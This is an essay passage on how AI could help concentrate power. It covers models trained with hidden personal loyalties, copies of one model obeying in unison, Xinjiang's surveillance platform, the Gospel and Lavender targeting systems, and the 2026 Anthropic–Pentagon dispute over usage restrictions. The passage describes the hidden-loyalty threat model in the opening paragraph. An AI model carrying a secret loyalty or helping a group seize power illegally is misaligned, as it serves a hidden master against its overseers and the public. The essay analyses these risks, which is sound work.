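Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see three dangers. A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone involved in building a model could train a hidden loyalty into it, so that other people would deploy it without knowing whom it served. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had weaker systems.

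The more people an order depends on, the less likely they are all to obey. If each commander independently has a 90% chance of obeying, all of them will obey 12% of the time when an order needs 20 commanders and 73% of the time when it needs three. Real commanders do not decide independently, because each watches what the others do. Copies of one AI model would act even more alike. A thousand copies given the same order in the same circumstances would probably nearly all obey or nearly all refuse, so whoever trained the model would have made the decision for all of them.

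Refusal has clearly mattered in some cases. In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. They wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit would not attack, and the coup collapsed on its third day. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. The troops did not remove them, and within three hours of the declaration 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law.

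In other cases, more than enough people obeyed. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989. The army replaced him, a military court jailed him, and other units killed at least hundreds of people. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in Poland told his roughly 500 men that those who did not feel up to shooting Jewish civilians could step aside. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen did so at first, and the battalion killed around 1,500 people that day.

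The two failed coups were sudden, and few people could be sure which side would win. The army in Beijing and the German police served established governments that could replace anyone who refused. AI would therefore be most useful to a leader whose forces might not obey, such as an elected president attempting a coup, and less useful to a dictator with loyal troops. However, the record probably understates how much refusal matters, because it leaves out orders that leaders never gave for fear of refusal. Governments also spend money to keep their forces loyal. The Stasi paid its officers far more than most East Germans earned and gave them access to special shops.

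The argument is currently weakest on physical work, because robots cannot yet patrol a city or arrest a crowd. A coup in 2026 would still need soldiers. AI can already do much of the desk work of repression, such as reading messages, drawing up lists and writing propaganda, which might remove some of the clerks and analysts who could object or leak.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers and governments train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, check models for hidden loyalties and avoid giving any single person control of the most capable systems. An AI trained this way might be harder to intimidate than a soldier, because it has no family to threaten. But it would have to judge what was legal from what its user told it, and coup leaders usually claim to be acting within the law. Yoon, for instance, invoked a power that the South Korean constitution gives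 the president. A government could also train the refusals out of an open-weight model. The proposal would work best where armed forces buy models they cannot alter on their own and courts or a parliament can check that they haven't altered them.

### Lists of suspects in Xinjiang

Automated surveillance has already helped a government detain people on a large scale. In Xinjiang, a region of western China that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and sends officers the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the system and reported in 2019 that the system flagged people for using too much electricity or driving a car registered to someone else.

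According to a secret police bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant internment camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention, together about two thirds of the list. The Chinese government says the camps were vocational centres that countered extremism. Its embassy in London called the leaked documents fabrications, but several independent experts judged them authentic.

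The platform did not save labour overall. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 security jobs that Xinjiang, a region of about 24 million people, advertised in the year to July 2017. That is nearly as many people as the Stasi's entire staff. The recruits ran checkpoints, visited homes, entered data and detained the people on the lists. The platform automated the search for suspects, but acting on its results took a growing police force, much as the cost estimate would predict.

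AI's contribution to this is less clear. Many of the known tests were simple rules that an ordinary database could apply. The platform mattered because it applied them to millions of people every day, and because the government had decided to detain so many on such slight grounds. Police with a current language model could also search for opinions, jokes and private doubts, which simple rules would mostly miss.

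### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli air force had enough weapons but too little analyst time to find targets. In its campaigns in Gaza in 2014 and 2021 it ran out of targets, and according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham it sometimes bombed the same places twice to keep up the pressure. In 2019 the military set up a division with hundreds of staff to produce targets faster. The division uses an AI system called the Gospel, which searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that seem to belong to militants. It recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on.

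Estimates of the gain in speed vary widely. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the new division had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, compared with 50 per year previously, which would be a 730-fold increase. A lecturer interviewed by the American broadcaster NPR estimated that about 20 officers would find 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel would find 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is 50 to 120 times as fast. The lower estimate seems more reliable, because NPR also reported that about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck during the 11-day war came from the Gospel, far fewer than Kohavi's figure would suggest.

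After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military no longer had a shortage of targets. By early November it said its targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets, and by mid-December it said it had struck more than 22,000. NPR could not establish how many of these came from the Gospel, the military's AI targeting system.

A second system, Lavender, identifies people as targets. In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described it to Abraham for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, which shared the accounts with the *Guardian*. The officers said that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military had approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding that about 90% of the names were correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 men were on it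 by mistake.

In earlier wars, officers discussed whether someone was a legitimate target, and a legal adviser then approved the decision. One of the six said he now spent about 20 seconds on each name and "had zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, compared with about 18 years at an hour per name. The officers also said that commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. They said the military often attacked these men at home, using cheap unguided bombs to save precision bombs for more important targets.

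The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It says that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that the "system" is only a database for comparing intelligence from different sources. Its rules require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful, and it says that it strikes only military targets and weighs the expected harm to civilians. The two accounts are partly compatible, because officers under pressure could spend only 20 seconds on a check that the rules require to be careful.

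Supporters of such systems argue that combining a computer's speed with human judgment can make attacks more precise. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against harm from weapons, responded by pointing to the widespread flattening of urban areas. Heidy Khlaaf, who also criticised Anthropic's nuclear classifier, told NPR that AI has high error rates in work that demands precision. A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a pro-Israel research group, found that the Gospel made some errors because analysts had thrown away the records of things they had decided were not targets, which left the system with few examples of non-targets.

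Automation increased the number of people whom the military could pick out individually, although a military can flatten a city without any AI, as air forces did in the Second World War. An official who had worked on earlier campaigns told the *Guardian* that the military had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members. As in Herley's model of crime, people who had not been worth the effort before became targets once each target took less effort. The remaining limits were bombs, aircraft and the willingness of commanders to accept civilian deaths. Commanders, not AI, set the number of civilians who could die for each junior militant.

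Automation has since moved closer to the weapons. According to internal documents that the newspaper *Haaretz* obtained in 2026, Israeli drones carry software that detects and classifies targets and decides whether to pass the information to commanders or troops.

### A supplier that refused

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, which gives the companies some power to refuse certain uses. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the freedom to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to make lethal decisions and that AI surveillance threatened civil liberties.

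On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The label threatened Anthropic's defence contract, worth up to $200 million, and its business with military contractors.

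The department argued that a private vendor should not dictate how the military uses what it has bought. It also said that Anthropic might keep hidden access to Claude after delivery, and that the department could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

Two courts have reached opposite results, partly because Hegseth relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that the company had no hidden access to models in national security systems. She also noted that, days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology.

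On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority did not think Anthropic had acted in bad faith, but held that the department could reasonably fear a company that builds restrictions into its model, because the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling allows the department to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

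Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse expected it to agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The full court had overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

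The appeals ruling is a setback for training models to refuse, because the majority treated the built-in restrictions themselves as grounds for concern. If it stands, a company that wants military contracts has a reason to leave such restrictions out. But the department's argument has some merit. A soldier who refuses an order can be tried by a military court, whereas a company's restriction applies to every copy of the model at once and is written by people voters didn't choose.

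Even if Anthropic wins, its refusal will be a limited check. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier. The refusal would stop the department only if every other capable supplier also refused and no open-weight model was good enough. Anthropic's restrictions were also narrow. They covered the surveillance of Americans but not of foreigners, and a system like Lavender might not count as fully autonomous if an officer approved each name, even in 20 seconds.

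### Leaked evidence and disputed misuse

Historians know so much about the Stasi because East Germany collapsed and its citizens saved the files. For governments still in power, most of the evidence comes from leaks. The figures for Xinjiang cover a single week in 2017. The account of Lavender comes mainly from six unnamed officers, who may have been more troubled by it than their colleagues. The military has not published the data needed to check their claims. Automation could make such leaks rarer, since an AI that replaces an intelligence officer probably won't leak information to journalists.

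Secrecy also hides the cases in which automation failed or made little difference. A government that bought a useless system would rarely admit it, and companies that sell surveillance tools have an incentive to exaggerate what the tools can do. Nobody outside these governments can yet say how many people they would have detained or killed without AI.

People also disagree about which uses count as misuse. The Chinese government describes its system in Xinjiang as a defence against terrorism, the Israeli military says its targeting is lawful, and the US Defense Department wanted Claude only for lawful purposes. Legality is a poor test because governments write the laws. East Germany's constitution protected the privacy of the post, but its criminal code punished only postal workers and their agents for violating it. After German reunification, courts convicted hardly any of the Stasi officers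 who had opened letters.
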